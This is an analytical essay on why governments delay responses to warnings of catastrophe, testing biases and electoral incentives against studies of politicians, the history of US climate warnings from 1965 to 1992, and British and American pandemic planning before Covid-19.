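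Some politicians read a version of the task that mentioned an election. They needed $14.65 million before they would wait, compared with $14 million for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mentioning the election also had no clearly greater effect on politicians with vulnerable seats. If anything, it seemed to affect those with safer seats more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if electoral pressure made politicians less willing to wait.

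Politicians in these experiments were thus about as impatient as the people they represent, and at least as prone to most of the errors tested. Protecting them from elections would not by itself produce the benchmark response. But their answers could not win or lose them votes, so the experiments are much better evidence of their judgement than of how strongly a real election would influence them.

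### Comparing officials who face elections with those who don't

Researchers can measure the influence of elections by comparing the choices officials make near an election with those they make further from one. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) surveyed more than 1,500 Canadian local politicians in three annual surveys. They asked the politicians to imagine a crumbling bridge, which could be repaired within months to give ten more years of use, or replaced over five years, with traffic jams for residents, by one that would last at least sixty. Most chose the new bridge every year, and how soon they faced an election made no detectable difference, even when the researchers compared the same politician's answers in different years.

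Beliefs about voters mattered more. Politicians who thought voters focus on the short term were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters focus on the long term. A version that emphasized the traffic jams more reduced support by about 12 points. But politicians may assume that voters think as they do, and their own impatience would then explain both their choice and their belief.

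The absence of an election effect is good evidence against the idea that politicians think about little except the next vote, but it has limits. Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, so many had little to fear. Elections might also have an effect only in the last few weeks beforehand. And voters can see a crumbling bridge and will thank somebody for fixing it, but they are much less likely to thank anyone for preventing a disaster.

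These comparisons work best when the law fixes the election date. A prime minister who can choose the date may call an election because things are going well, and any difference in spending could then come from those favourable conditions rather than the election. New governments also tend to start expensive programmes early because they arrive with plans. Texas offers a cleaner test because its state senators draw lots after each redistricting to decide who serves two years before the next election and who serves four. If the two groups voted differently on prevention, the difference would be hard to attribute to anything but the time until their next election.

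Comparing elected officials with appointed ones is usually less reliable because the two groups differ in more than elections. Governments often appoint people for their expertise, give them narrower duties and let them serve longer. Many appointees also answer to an elected minister, who can pass electoral pressure on to them. Removing elections doesn't make officials impartial, either. McAndrews, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied Canadian senators, who are appointed and never face re-election, and found that their racial and regional identities influenced whose opinions they chose to learn about. The study did not test whether senators plan further ahead.

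Interviews can at least identify reasons for inaction that have nothing to do with voters. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed people involved in governing the risks of new technologies. They included civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and people from civil society and business. The four main themes of the interviews were scepticism, realism, influence and governance outside government. A civil servant who doubts a risk, or has little influence over the response, may do nothing about it without thinking about elections. But interviews are less useful for choosing between explanations, because people seldom recognize their own biases, and what one person calls realism another might call normalcy bias.

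Comparing democracies with governments that face no elections provides the widest contrast, but it is also the most confounded comparison because the two differ in other ways that could produce the same result. If elections were the main obstacle to prevention, governments without them should prepare better, but the history of famine suggests otherwise. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no major famine has occurred in a working democracy with a free press, whereas China's government, which faced no competitive elections, presided over one that killed tens of millions of people around 1960. Yet China was also very poor, and its officials concealed bad harvests. A free press may matter as much as elections. Healy and Malhotra cite research by Besley and Burgess (2002), who found that politicians in India responded more actively to crises where the media had a greater presence.

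Comparing governments with and without elections gives even weaker evidence for unprecedented risks. There are no past disasters to count, so researchers would have to compare spending, which governments without elections often keep secret. A ruler who fears a coup may also have a shorter horizon than a prime minister whose next election is four years away. No good study seems to have compared how the two kinds of government prepare for such risks, and a few examples in either direction would be weak evidence.

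### Refusals that depend on the date

In a single case, investigators can look for changes that coincide with an election. An impatient official gives costs gradually less weight the later they fall, while for a vote-seeker the weight drops suddenly on election day. At a discount rate of 27 per cent a year, moving a bill from one month before an election to one month after it makes the bill only about 4 per cent less burdensome to an impatient official. If that two-month delay turns a firm refusal into approval, the election explains the change much better than impatience does. An official with normalcy bias would have no reason to change position, because the danger looks just as unlikely after the vote.

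Another test is whether a minister will order a cheap study. Voters rarely notice studies, so a minister who believes the warning but fears the cost can order one now and leave the expensive programme until later. Refusing both suggests disbelief, unless the minister expects the study itself to cause a public row. Investigators can also look at what ministers do after winning an election. If a minister wins comfortably, has the money and still does nothing for two years, the approaching election was probably not the main obstacle.

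Officials who cannot run again are useful for the same reason, although many still want to help their party or find another job. Some countries have also created institutions to represent future generations, who cannot vote.

A delay just before an election may be due to other deadlines. Legislatures often have few working days before an election, as the US Congress did before the midterms of November 2026, and even a popular bill may run out of time. A treasury may also refuse every new programme until the next budget. Before blaming the election, investigators should check whether measures with quick, visible benefits passed in the same weeks. If the legislature approved new relief payments while it postponed a prevention programme of similar size and complexity, a crowded calendar does not explain the delay well.

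## Checking the tests on climate warnings, 1965 to 1992

Climate change is the first case for checking the four tests. Scientists gave governments numerical forecasts decades before the damage was widely visible, and many of the early warnings went to the US government.

### The warning to President Johnson

In 1965 the President's Science Advisory Committee gave Lyndon Johnson an early warning in *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report on pollution with an appendix on carbon dioxide. In the appendix, the oceanographer Roger Revelle and four colleagues predicted that burning coal, oil and gas would raise carbon dioxide in the air to about 25 per cent above its nineteenth-century level by 2000. They calculated that this could warm the Earth's surface by 0.6 to 4 °C, depending on how much moister the air became, but thought the method probably overestimated the warming. Past temperatures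 did not settle the matter, because the world had cooled by about 0.1 °C between 1940 and 1960 while carbon dioxide was rising quickly.

Revelle's group asked for better measurements and computer models, and for research into cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles on the oceans. They thought the spreading might cost $500 million a year, which they did not consider excessive. They did not propose burning less fuel. Johnson published the report and asked government departments to tell him how they could act on it. Research continued, but the American Institute of Physics, in its history of the subject, describes climate scientists as too few and too disorganized to win a unified national programme. Their budgets would rise for a few years and then stagnate.

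Under the benchmark, Johnson had no clear reason to restrict fuel in 1965, because nobody could estimate the harm, but he did have reason to fund research. The government funded some, though perhaps too little.

### Synthetic fuels and the Charney report

The energy crisis of the 1970s made carbon dioxide a political problem. In 1977, the National Academies' *Overview and Recommendations* warned that countries might have to reverse the growth in fossil fuel use if further research confirmed the danger. But President Jimmy Carter wanted to replace imported oil with American coal. In July 1979 he proposed an $88 billion plan to make liquid fuel from coal and shale, which would release more carbon dioxide than the fuels Americans were already burning.

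That summer, at the request of the White House science office, a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the evidence. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, the group's report, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3 °C, with a probable error of 1.5 °C either way. The group expected the doubling by about 2030 if fossil fuel use grew by 4 per cent a year, but not until well into the twenty-second century if it stopped growing. They searched for an overlooked effect that could make the warming negligible and found none. They could not predict regional changes in climate, so they could not estimate the harm to people.

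They also thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades. In that case, people might see no clear sign of it until a large change had become inevitable. The foreword concluded that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

*Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) gives the fullest account of the government's reply. In April 1980 Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, read a draft report on the danger by another White House office. He called spreading alarm about such uncertain hazards during a crisis over energy, inflation and foreign affairs "a serious disservice to the public". But three months earlier, Press had asked the National Academy of Sciences whether it would study the economic and political effects of climate change.

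Press was therefore willing to have the danger studied but not publicized, seven months before an election. An official who puts off costly action until after a vote might behave this way, but so might one with honest doubts, and Press was right that the harm was uncertain. We cannot tell from his letters alone which kind of official he was.

In June 1980 Congress passed a law that set a target of 2 million barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1992 and ordered a three-year study of carbon dioxide. Press's office supplied the first $250,000, but most of the work then stopped until the rest of the money arrived a year later. One official had argued that the fuel programme's emissions were insignificant because they would add only about 1 per cent to the world's emissions from all other sources. That argument leaves out the size of the loss, since 1 per cent of a very large harm could still have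 been worth preventing.

### Two reports in one week

In October 1983 the Carbon Dioxide Assessment Committee, chaired by the physicist William Nierenberg, published *Changing climate*, the study that Congress had ordered. The members accepted the earlier range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide but thought the lower half more likely. They expected the concentration to reach 600 parts per million, roughly double its natural level, around 2070, and the sea to rise by about 70 centimetres in a century. They wrote that they were "deeply concerned" but recommended research and no immediate change in energy policy.

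Two days earlier, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had published a more alarming forecast, which the Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported as a rise of 2 °C by 2040 and 5 °C by 2100. The EPA expected carbon dioxide to double only about ten years sooner than the Academy did, so much of the disagreement was about how strongly the climate would respond and about other gases such as methane.

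The EPA's staff found that even a worldwide ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would only reduce the warming by 2100 from 5 to 3.5 °C, and they judged such a ban politically and economically impossible. Many readers concluded that little could be done. *Can we delay a greenhouse warming*, a conference talk by a researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, disputed that reading. By the EPA's own figures, the ban would have removed 30 per cent of the warming, so the real objection was its cost. According to Gizmodo, the EPA's staff also argued that an early start might make the move away from fossil fuels more gradual and cheaper. Officials in Ronald Reagan's administration called the EPA report "unnecessarily alarmist" and cited the Academy's calmer report against it.

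Historians disagree about why the Academy's report was so calm in tone. In 2008 Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that most of the scientists on the committee were more worried than the report's summary suggested, and that Nierenberg had favoured the views of the committee's two economists for political reasons. Nierenberg's son Nicolas and colleagues replied that the whole committee had agreed to the summary, which a staff member had drafted. They also found that all but two of the outside reviewers thought the report was well balanced. One of the two complained that its message was "let's cool it", and the other wanted it to be more reassuring.

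The reply's first author is the chairman's son, but the documents he and his co-authors cite are good evidence against the charge that the chairman overruled his colleagues. They are weaker evidence about emphasis, because members may sign a summary they would have written differently, and he and his co-authors could not find the draft that the reviewers saw. The dispute affects the diagnosis because, if Oreskes and her co-authors are right, the warning weakened before it reached the politicians. On either account, the Academy had advised Reagan's officials against immediate changes to energy policy, so the officials' decision to wait is poor evidence of bias.

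### From Hansen's testimony to the climate convention

On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA climatologist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that he was 99 per cent confident the recent warming was not a chance fluctuation. He blamed the greenhouse effect. His models projected further warming under three scenarios for future emissions. Many climatologists agreed that the planet would warm but thought he had claimed more than the evidence so far supported.

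Politicians responded quickly. That August George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that year to assess the science. But after Bush took office, his budget staff edited Hansen's testimony for a 1989 hearing to make Hansen's conclusions sound less certain.

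In November 1989 ministers from more than 60 countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. The Dutch hosts wanted industrial countries to stabilize their carbon dioxide emissions by 2000. The United States, Japan, Britain and the Soviet Union would not agree to a firm target, and the final declaration attributed the goal only to "many" industrialized nations.

In *Losing Earth* (2018), Nathaniel Rich argues that the world nearly adopted a binding agreement at the Noordwijk meeting, and he gives Bush's chief of staff, John Sununu, much of the blame for its failure. The journalist Robinson Meyer replied that Rich was too lenient towards the Republican Party and the fossil fuel industry. A binding agreement also seems to have been further off than Rich suggests. The meeting could produce only a political declaration, formal treaty talks did not begin until 1991, and US ratification would then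 have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A firm target at Noordwijk might still have made a stronger treaty more likely.

In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC predicted warming of about 0.3 °C a decade if emissions kept growing, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5 °C. It did not expect unequivocal proof from temperature records for at least another ten years. In 1992 governments agreed a climate convention, opened for signature in Rio de Janeiro, that committed them to preventing dangerous interference with the climate. They accepted that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. But at American insistence, the convention gave industrial countries only a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The US Senate approved the convention that October. By 2000, US greenhouse gas emissions were about 15 per cent above their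 1990 level.

### How accurate the forecasts were

| Forecast | Outcome or later estimate |
|---|---|
| 1965: carbon dioxide about 25% above its nineteenth-century level by 2000 | About 29% above |
| 1979: 3 °C for doubled carbon dioxide, give or take 1.5 °C | IPCC in 2021: 3 °C, likely range 2.5 to 4 °C |
| 1983 (Academy): 600 parts per million around 2070 | About 425 in the mid-2020s; about 540 by 2070 if recent growth continues |
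| 1988: Hansen's middle scenario | Overestimated later warming by about half, mainly because other gases rose less than he assumed |
| 1990: 0.3 °C a decade | A little over 0.2 °C a decade |

The Bay Planning Coalition (2015) praised the 1965 forecast for a different reason. It compared the predicted rise of 14 to 30 per cent with an actual rise of 15.5 per cent between 1965 and 2000. But Revelle's group measured from the nineteenth century, and on that baseline the actual rise was close to the top of the range.

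A standard approximation allows a similar check on the 1979 estimate. If *S* is the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, then a rise in its concentration from *C*₀ to *C* eventually produces warming of

*S* × log₂(*C*/*C*₀)

Charney's group put the carbon dioxide concentration at about 290 parts per million in the mid-nineteenth century and 334 in 1979. The expected warming by 1979 was 0.3 °C if *S* was 1.5, and 0.9 °C if *S* was 4.5. The oceans would have delayed part of that warming, and natural variation could hide much of the rest. Officials in 1979 could not have told a mild danger from a severe one by looking at temperature records, so the lack of obvious warming was hardly evidence of safety.

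By the mid-2020s the carbon dioxide concentration was about 425 parts per million, compared with about 280 before industrialization. The same formula gives eventual warming of 0.9, 1.8 or 2.7 °C for the low, middle and high values of *S*. The planet had warmed by about 1.4 °C, which fits the middle value if the oceans are still delaying part of the effect. This is only a rough check, because other greenhouse gases add warming and air pollution offsets some of it. In a more careful check, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the observations, and the number rose to 14 when the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

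Waiting for more evidence was reasonable in 1965, when the possible warming ranged from slight to severe and nobody had costed a cut in emissions. In 1979, uncertainty was still a fair argument against an immediate ban on coal, but it did not justify subsidizing synthetic fuels, because that would increase the danger.

In 1980 an Academy panel led by the economist Thomas Schelling defended waiting by arguing that "we can learn faster than the problem can develop". That prediction was wrong about the most important number, which is how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC's likely range was still 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 2013, and by the time it narrowed in 2021, the concentration of carbon dioxide had risen by about 80 parts per million since the Charney report. Scientists did learn in the meantime that people were causing the warming. The Academy committee's preference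 for the lower half of the range was also mistaken. The committee based this partly on how little the planet had warmed, though its experts had cautioned that the inference would fail if something else was affecting the climate. Air pollution was in fact masking some of the warming.

By the early 1990s economists had begun to calculate the benchmark response. William Nordhaus, who had worked on the 1983 report, favoured a carbon tax that started at a few dollars a ton. William Cline, who gave more weight to future generations, wanted deep cuts in emissions. They disagreed widely, but both concluded that the right response was larger than zero. Waiting for proof was therefore no longer a good reason to refuse a small tax, though it could still be a reason to refuse Cline's deep cuts.

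### Which explanations fit the replies

The best evidence for normalcy bias comes from the public. Scientists' estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide barely changed between 1979 and 1990, but public attention jumped in the hot summer of 1988. A review of polls by Matthew Nisbet and Teresa Myers found that the share of Americans who had heard of the greenhouse effect rose from 39 per cent in 1986 to 58 per cent in 1988. In a 2006 article on why global warming "does not scare us (yet)", the psychologist Elke Weber argued that people take precautions mainly when they feel worried, and that statistics about a distant danger worry them much less than personal experience of harm does. Most people knew climate change only from descriptions, so they felt little alarm even if they believed the scientists.

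Weber did not think that frightening people would solve this. She suggested that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more fear of one danger can reduce concern about another. They also tend to stop after one precaution, even when several would help. But her theory explains voters better than it explains officials who spent years reading technical reports. The events of 1988 are also an imperfect test, because Hansen offered new evidence in the same weeks as the drought, and some of the extra attention was a sensible response to his testimony.

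The absurdity heuristic explains very little. Johnson's advisers discussed spreading floating particles across the oceans without embarrassment, and Congress paid for a long technical study. Critics in government usually complained about uncertainty, which evidence could resolve. Sununu, a trained engineer, attacked the climate models on technical grounds. The oil industry also took the subject seriously in private. *The Greenhouse Effect* (Jacobs, Griffiths and colleagues, 1988) was a confidential study prepared for Shell and completed in 1986.

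Scope insensitivity is harder to judge. In 1983 the EPA forecast much more warming than the Academy, yet neither recommended an immediate change in energy policy. The EPA's staff held back because they thought no feasible policy would achieve much, not because they were indifferent to the scale of the warming. Few of the early reports put a monetary value on the damage, so investigators cannot compare what officials would have paid to avoid 2 °C and 5 °C of warming.

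Electoral incentives could explain the general pattern of paying for studies and postponing costs, since the benefits of cutting emissions would arrive decades after the officials who ordered the cuts had left office. But the timing of Bush's decisions does not suggest that he feared voters would punish him for acting on climate. He promised action shortly before the 1988 election, won comfortably, and then resisted a target with three years to go before the next election. Elections may still have had some influence, because a target, unlike a promise, might have raised voters' energy bills.

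Cost and national interest explain the resistance to binding targets more directly than bias does. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and shares the benefit with the whole world, so even a government free of bias has a reason to let others go first. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991. Their politicians had the same scientific reports as Bush and also faced elections. Biases that all people share cannot by themselves explain why these governments acted and his did not. Differences in energy supply and in the power of particular industries are more promising explanations.

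Organized opposition became important only towards the end of the period. American companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose mandatory cuts, and the notes to The Parrot and the Igloo describe a 1991 advertising campaign by electric utilities to "reposition global warming". These campaigns came too late to explain the replies of 1965, 1979 or 1983. Party loyalty was also weaker than it later became. According to the American Institute of Physics, Republican opposition to regulating greenhouse gases became nearly uniform in the early twenty-first century.

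By 1992 governments had acknowledged the danger in a treaty but refused to accept a binding limit on emissions. Disbelief therefore explains only part of the delay, and tests for normalcy bias and the absurdity heuristic can detect only that part. If officials believed a warning, an investigator would still have to ask who would pay for the response.

Warnings about AI are harder to check in this way. Scientists could measure carbon dioxide to within about 0.1 parts per million and calculate how much heat it traps, but no single measurement tracks the danger from AI. Climate change began gradually, with early signs such as warmer air and rising seas, and governments that acted late could still prevent some of the harm. An AI system that caused human extinction might give no such warning, and nobody would be left to correct the policy afterwards. AI capabilities have also advanced much faster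 than the climate has changed, so officials who wait for better evidence may have years rather than decades to respond.

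## Checking the tests on pandemic preparedness before Covid-19

Governments had lived through several pandemics before Covid-19, expected another and had written plans for it, so disbelief in the danger explains little of why they were unprepared. The US government had also once acted quickly on a weak warning, which turned out to be an expensive false alarm.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

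In early 1976 a recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, refused hospital treatment for influenza, went on an overnight hike and died. Laboratory tests found swine flu in him and several others, and blood samples suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and most people under 50 had no immunity to it. But investigators found no spread beyond the base.

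*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an official review that the health secretary later commissioned, describes what happened next. On 10 March, outside experts met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody mentioned a figure at the meeting. Three days later the agency's director, David Sencer, finished a memorandum that called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility" and recommended vaccinating the whole population. On 15 March David Mathews, then health secretary, told the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans that year. The warning had grown stronger at each step as it passed from office to office, without any new evidence.

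Electoral incentives favoured action. Mathews told the reviewers that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to justify the spending. Sencer advised in his memorandum that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford was campaigning for his party's nomination when he announced the programme, though Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that he simply wanted to protect public health.

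Congress provided $135 million. Manufacturers would not release the vaccine until the government took on the risk of lawsuits, so vaccination began only in October. In ten weeks more than 40 million people were vaccinated, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The pandemic never came, and in December officials suspended the programme because vaccinated people seemed more likely to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis. Early estimates put the risk of the syndrome at about 1 in 105,000 and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million, which implies about 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. More than 30 of the patients died, according to History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons*, though a few of them would probably have developed the syndrome anyway.

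The spending looks more justified when judged by the benchmark than by the outcome. Suppose there was a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic, a 2 per cent chance that any pandemic would be as severe as 1918, and a million deaths if it was. The expected toll was then 400 deaths. At $2.3 million per death, which is roughly today's figure of $13 million converted to 1976 prices, the expected loss was $920 million. Even at these low odds, the programme would have been worth its cost if it prevented about 15 per cent of the expected deaths.

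That calculation justifies making the vaccine, but not giving it to people before the virus had spread. At the March meeting Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of using it. He got no answer. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile, because immunity takes two weeks to develop after vaccination and air travellers could carry the virus across the country in less time. Sceptical state officials later said they could have vaccinated their residents within two months of a new outbreak, though nobody knew whether that would have been soon enough. But only the order to manufacture was urgent, because the suppliers of the eggs used to grow the vaccine needed a decision within two weeks. Neustadt and Fineberg thought Sencer should have postponed the decision to vaccinate.

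They blamed overconfidence in theories built on very few past pandemics, and "group think" (suppressing doubts to preserve agreement) among specialists who knew one another well. They also expected people to accuse the CDC of crying wolf when it next proposed something new. Sencer and Millar, who had run the programme, drew a different lesson in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argued that a government should do too much rather than too little when people could die, though they accepted that the decision to start vaccinating was open to serious question. They also recalled that the CDC had played down the comparison with 1918, but Sencer's memorandum listed the 1918 death toll as its second fact, and the memorandum is better evidence than a thirty-year-old memory.

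The doubts raised in 1976 help check the test for the absurdity heuristic. Officials at the budget office suspected that the CDC had invented the emergency to get money, and they challenged its cost estimates without examining the science. Alexander urged caution on the medical principle that doctors should not put foreign material into 200 million bodies without clear need. Events supported both sets of doubts, but only Alexander's objection would count as sound under the test, which is the right result.

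### Money between outbreaks

The next serious alarm was SARS, a coronavirus that appeared in China in late 2002. It killed 774 of the 8,096 people known to have caught it, according to Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19. Britain had four cases and no deaths. Soon afterwards, a strain of bird flu began killing people in Asia, and in November 2005 President George W. Bush published a pandemic influenza strategy and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. Congress provided about $6.1 billion over the next two years, and added about $7.7 billion in emergency money when a new swine flu caused a pandemic in 2009. The swine flu killed an estimated 284,000 people worldwide, but its impact was smaller than a typical flu season's.

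Routine funding shrank in the meantime. Federal grants for state and local health emergencies fell from about $940 million a year in the early 2000s to about $675 million in 2019, and grants to prepare hospitals fell from $515 million to about $265 million. Inflation made the real cuts larger. The government also handed out about 85 million high-grade masks from its stockpile in 2009 and never replaced most of them.

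This resembles the budget pattern that normalcy bias predicts, in which spending follows incidents instead of estimates of the risk. But some of the increases were sensible. SARS was new evidence that a coronavirus could be deadly, and most of the 2009 money went to fighting a pandemic that had already begun. The early grants were also unusually large because of the anthrax attacks of 2001. The slow decline between outbreaks is better evidence of the bias, since nobody had found that pandemics were becoming less likely. But funding would have declined in the same way if voters rewarded relief and overlooked preparedness.

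### Exercises that predicted failure

In October 2016 about 950 British officials and health workers took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, up to half the population caught the virus and between 200,000 and 400,000 people died. The organizers concluded that Britain's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Social care was a particular weakness, because care homes could not have taken all the patients hospitals needed to discharge. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons, and officials had fully acted on no more than eight of them by the time Covid-19 arrived.

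Cygnus also gave players no chance to practise stopping the virus, because the scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, when the virus was already widespread. A smaller exercise that year, Alice, simulated an outbreak of MERS, which, like Covid-19, is caused by a coronavirus. Its participants raised questions about quarantine, contact tracing and protective equipment.

The US health department ran the Crimson Contagion exercise between January and August 2019 with 12 states and many federal agencies. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, and 110 million Americans fell ill, 7.7 million needed hospital treatment and 586,000 died. Participants disagreed about which federal agency was in charge, lacked money for the response and could not get enough masks and ventilators. The draft report is dated October 2019, only about two months before the first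 reports from Wuhan, so the department's failure to fix these problems is weaker evidence of neglect than Britain's three years of slow progress after Cygnus.

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. It also criticised a cycle of panic and neglect in preparing for pandemics. A month later the first Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second of 195 countries for preparedness, with scores of 83.5 and 77.9 out of 100. Both went on to have many more Covid-19 deaths per person than countries with much lower scores.

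The index measured laboratories, laws and plans, but a high score could not guarantee that leaders would use them well. Its record is slightly better than this comparison suggests, because rich countries have older populations and count their deaths more completely. When Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for both, higher scores were associated with fewer deaths on average, though the United States remained an exception. Hallett points out that a British minister who was told the country was well prepared should have asked what it was prepared for.

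### Britain's plan for influenza

Matt Hancock became Britain's health secretary in July 2018. His first briefing described pandemic influenza as the government's highest risk, with a 3 per cent chance each year and 750,000 deaths in a "reasonable worst case". The 3 per cent came from the three influenza pandemics of the twentieth century, which killed about 270,000 people in Britain between them, or 2,700 a year on average. Multiplying the 3 per cent by the worst-case toll would overstate the risk, at 22,500 deaths a year. British departments typically value preventing a death at about £2 million, so even a measure that prevented a tenth of the 2,700 deaths would be worth £540 million a year, far more than it costs to rewrite a pandemic strategy.

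The strategy in force dated from 2011. Its planners assumed that half the population might fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of those would die, which would be 837,500 deaths in the 2020 population. They thought it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus, so they aimed to "cope with" up to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. They hoped the same plan would work for other diseases. Officials noted in 2018 and 2019 that it needed a "refresh", by which they meant minor changes. Ministers virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived.

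Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, traced the narrow focus to the national risk assessments. In the 2019 edition, the worst case was 820,000 deaths for influenza and 200 for any other new infectious disease. Officials based the smaller figure on SARS. The government's scientific advisers had said that an outbreak on that scale was likely, but that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. The health department nevertheless used SARS as the worst case, as if the lack of an estimate for larger outbreaks meant that the risk was low.

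Officials also relied on a plan that may never have existed. Between 2008 and 2019 the risk assessments repeatedly described a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for it and received only interim plans that individual health agencies had written for their own use.

Some people inside government objected. In October 2013 the chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, told the prime minister, David Cameron, that officials used the national risk assessment well for handling emergencies but less consistently for preventing them. He repeated the point to officials twice in 2014 and later said he had begun "to sound like a broken record". The government heard his warning but then failed to change its plans.

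Hallett concluded that groupthink often undermined the advice ministers received, and that ministers did not challenge that advice enough. She has good evidence that advisers lacked independent scrutiny. Groupthink is a less useful diagnosis, because Neustadt and Fineberg blamed it for an excessive response in 1976 and she blames it for an inadequate one. It can explain why a mistake went uncorrected, but not why the mistake was to prepare too little.

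Hindsight may also make the British planners look worse than they were. Experts across the Western world ranked influenza as the greatest pandemic threat, and it still is. The inquiry's expert witnesses said it would be unreasonable to expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19, and Hallett agreed. Her narrower criticism, that the risk assessment should have included a coronavirus pandemic, is stronger because SARS and MERS had shown that new coronaviruses could kill, which made such a pandemic foreseeable.

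But she goes too far in recommending that planners give less weight to likelihood. A treasury that ignored likelihood could not choose between preparing for a pandemic and preparing for an asteroid strike. Planners who cannot estimate a disaster's probability can still test whether a measure is worthwhile across a range of probabilities, as the benchmark requires.

### Doubling and delay

People who accept that a disease is dangerous may still misjudge how soon it will overwhelm them. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant proportion, because people assume its growth is closer to a straight line. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed in 1975 that people who saw the first few numbers of such a series grossly underestimated the later ones.

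If infections double every *d* days, an initial number *N* grows after *t* days to

*N* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Suppose a country has 1,000 infections and the number doubles every three days. Someone who noticed only the first increase might expect another 1,000 every three days:

| Day | Doubling every three days | Adding 1,000 every three days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 9 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
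| 21 | 128,000 | 8,000 |
| 30 | 1,024,000 | 11,000 |

The two forecasts agree on day 3, but by day 30 one is more than 90 times the other. At this rate, infections multiply by about five in a week (2^(7/3)), so a minister who waits to see whether the problem is serious will face a much larger one.

In its November 2025 findings on the political decisions of the pandemic, the British inquiry judged the government's early response "too little, too late", called February 2020 a lost month and described a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of government. Ministers announced a lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave, a reduction of 48 per cent. If infections had simply been doubling every three days, the reduction would have been about 80 per cent, but many people had already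 begun to keep apart after the government advised it on 16 March. The inquiry also thought that earlier restrictions might have made a full lockdown shorter or unnecessary. These estimates depend on models of how people would have behaved, so the evidence that the delay did harm is stronger than the evidence for any exact figure.

A late decision can result from a wrong estimate of the growth rate rather than from exponential growth bias. In mid-March 2020, Britain's scientific advisers were using a doubling time of about five or six days, which they later shortened to three or four. In thirty days, 1,000 infections become 64,000 if they double every five days, but about a million if they double every three. An official who calculated perfectly from the wrong figure would still have greatly underestimated the threat. To identify the bias, investigators need to find someone who had the right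 doubling time and still expected too few cases. The bias can be corrected. Joris Lammers and colleagues found in 2020 that Americans underestimated how fast coronavirus cases were growing, and that those who learned to avoid the mistake became more supportive of social distancing.

### Where the tests point

One of the clearest signs of normalcy bias is planning for nothing worse than the worst event on record. British planning for diseases other than influenza shows this sign, since its scenario was essentially a repeat of SARS. But for influenza, officials planned for 820,000 deaths, well above the 228,000 of 1918 even after allowing for population growth. They could therefore imagine a disaster larger than any they had known, as long as it was of a familiar kind. Normalcy bias explains the lack of a scenario for a coronavirus outbreak worse than SARS fairly well, but it explains the influenza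 plans poorly.

Officials ranked a pandemic as the country's top risk, so the absurdity heuristic explains almost nothing about how they treated the danger. It might explain their approach to lockdowns. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury from 2010 to 2016, told the inquiry that nobody thought a lockdown possible until China imposed one, so the Treasury never planned for its cost. There was also a principled reason to avoid compulsory measures. The 2011 strategy relied on voluntary compliance, and Hancock testified that ministers had reaffirmed this as deliberate policy in 2017. People who value liberty highly may have rejected compulsion without finding it absurd, though they could still have studied what to do if voluntary advice failed.

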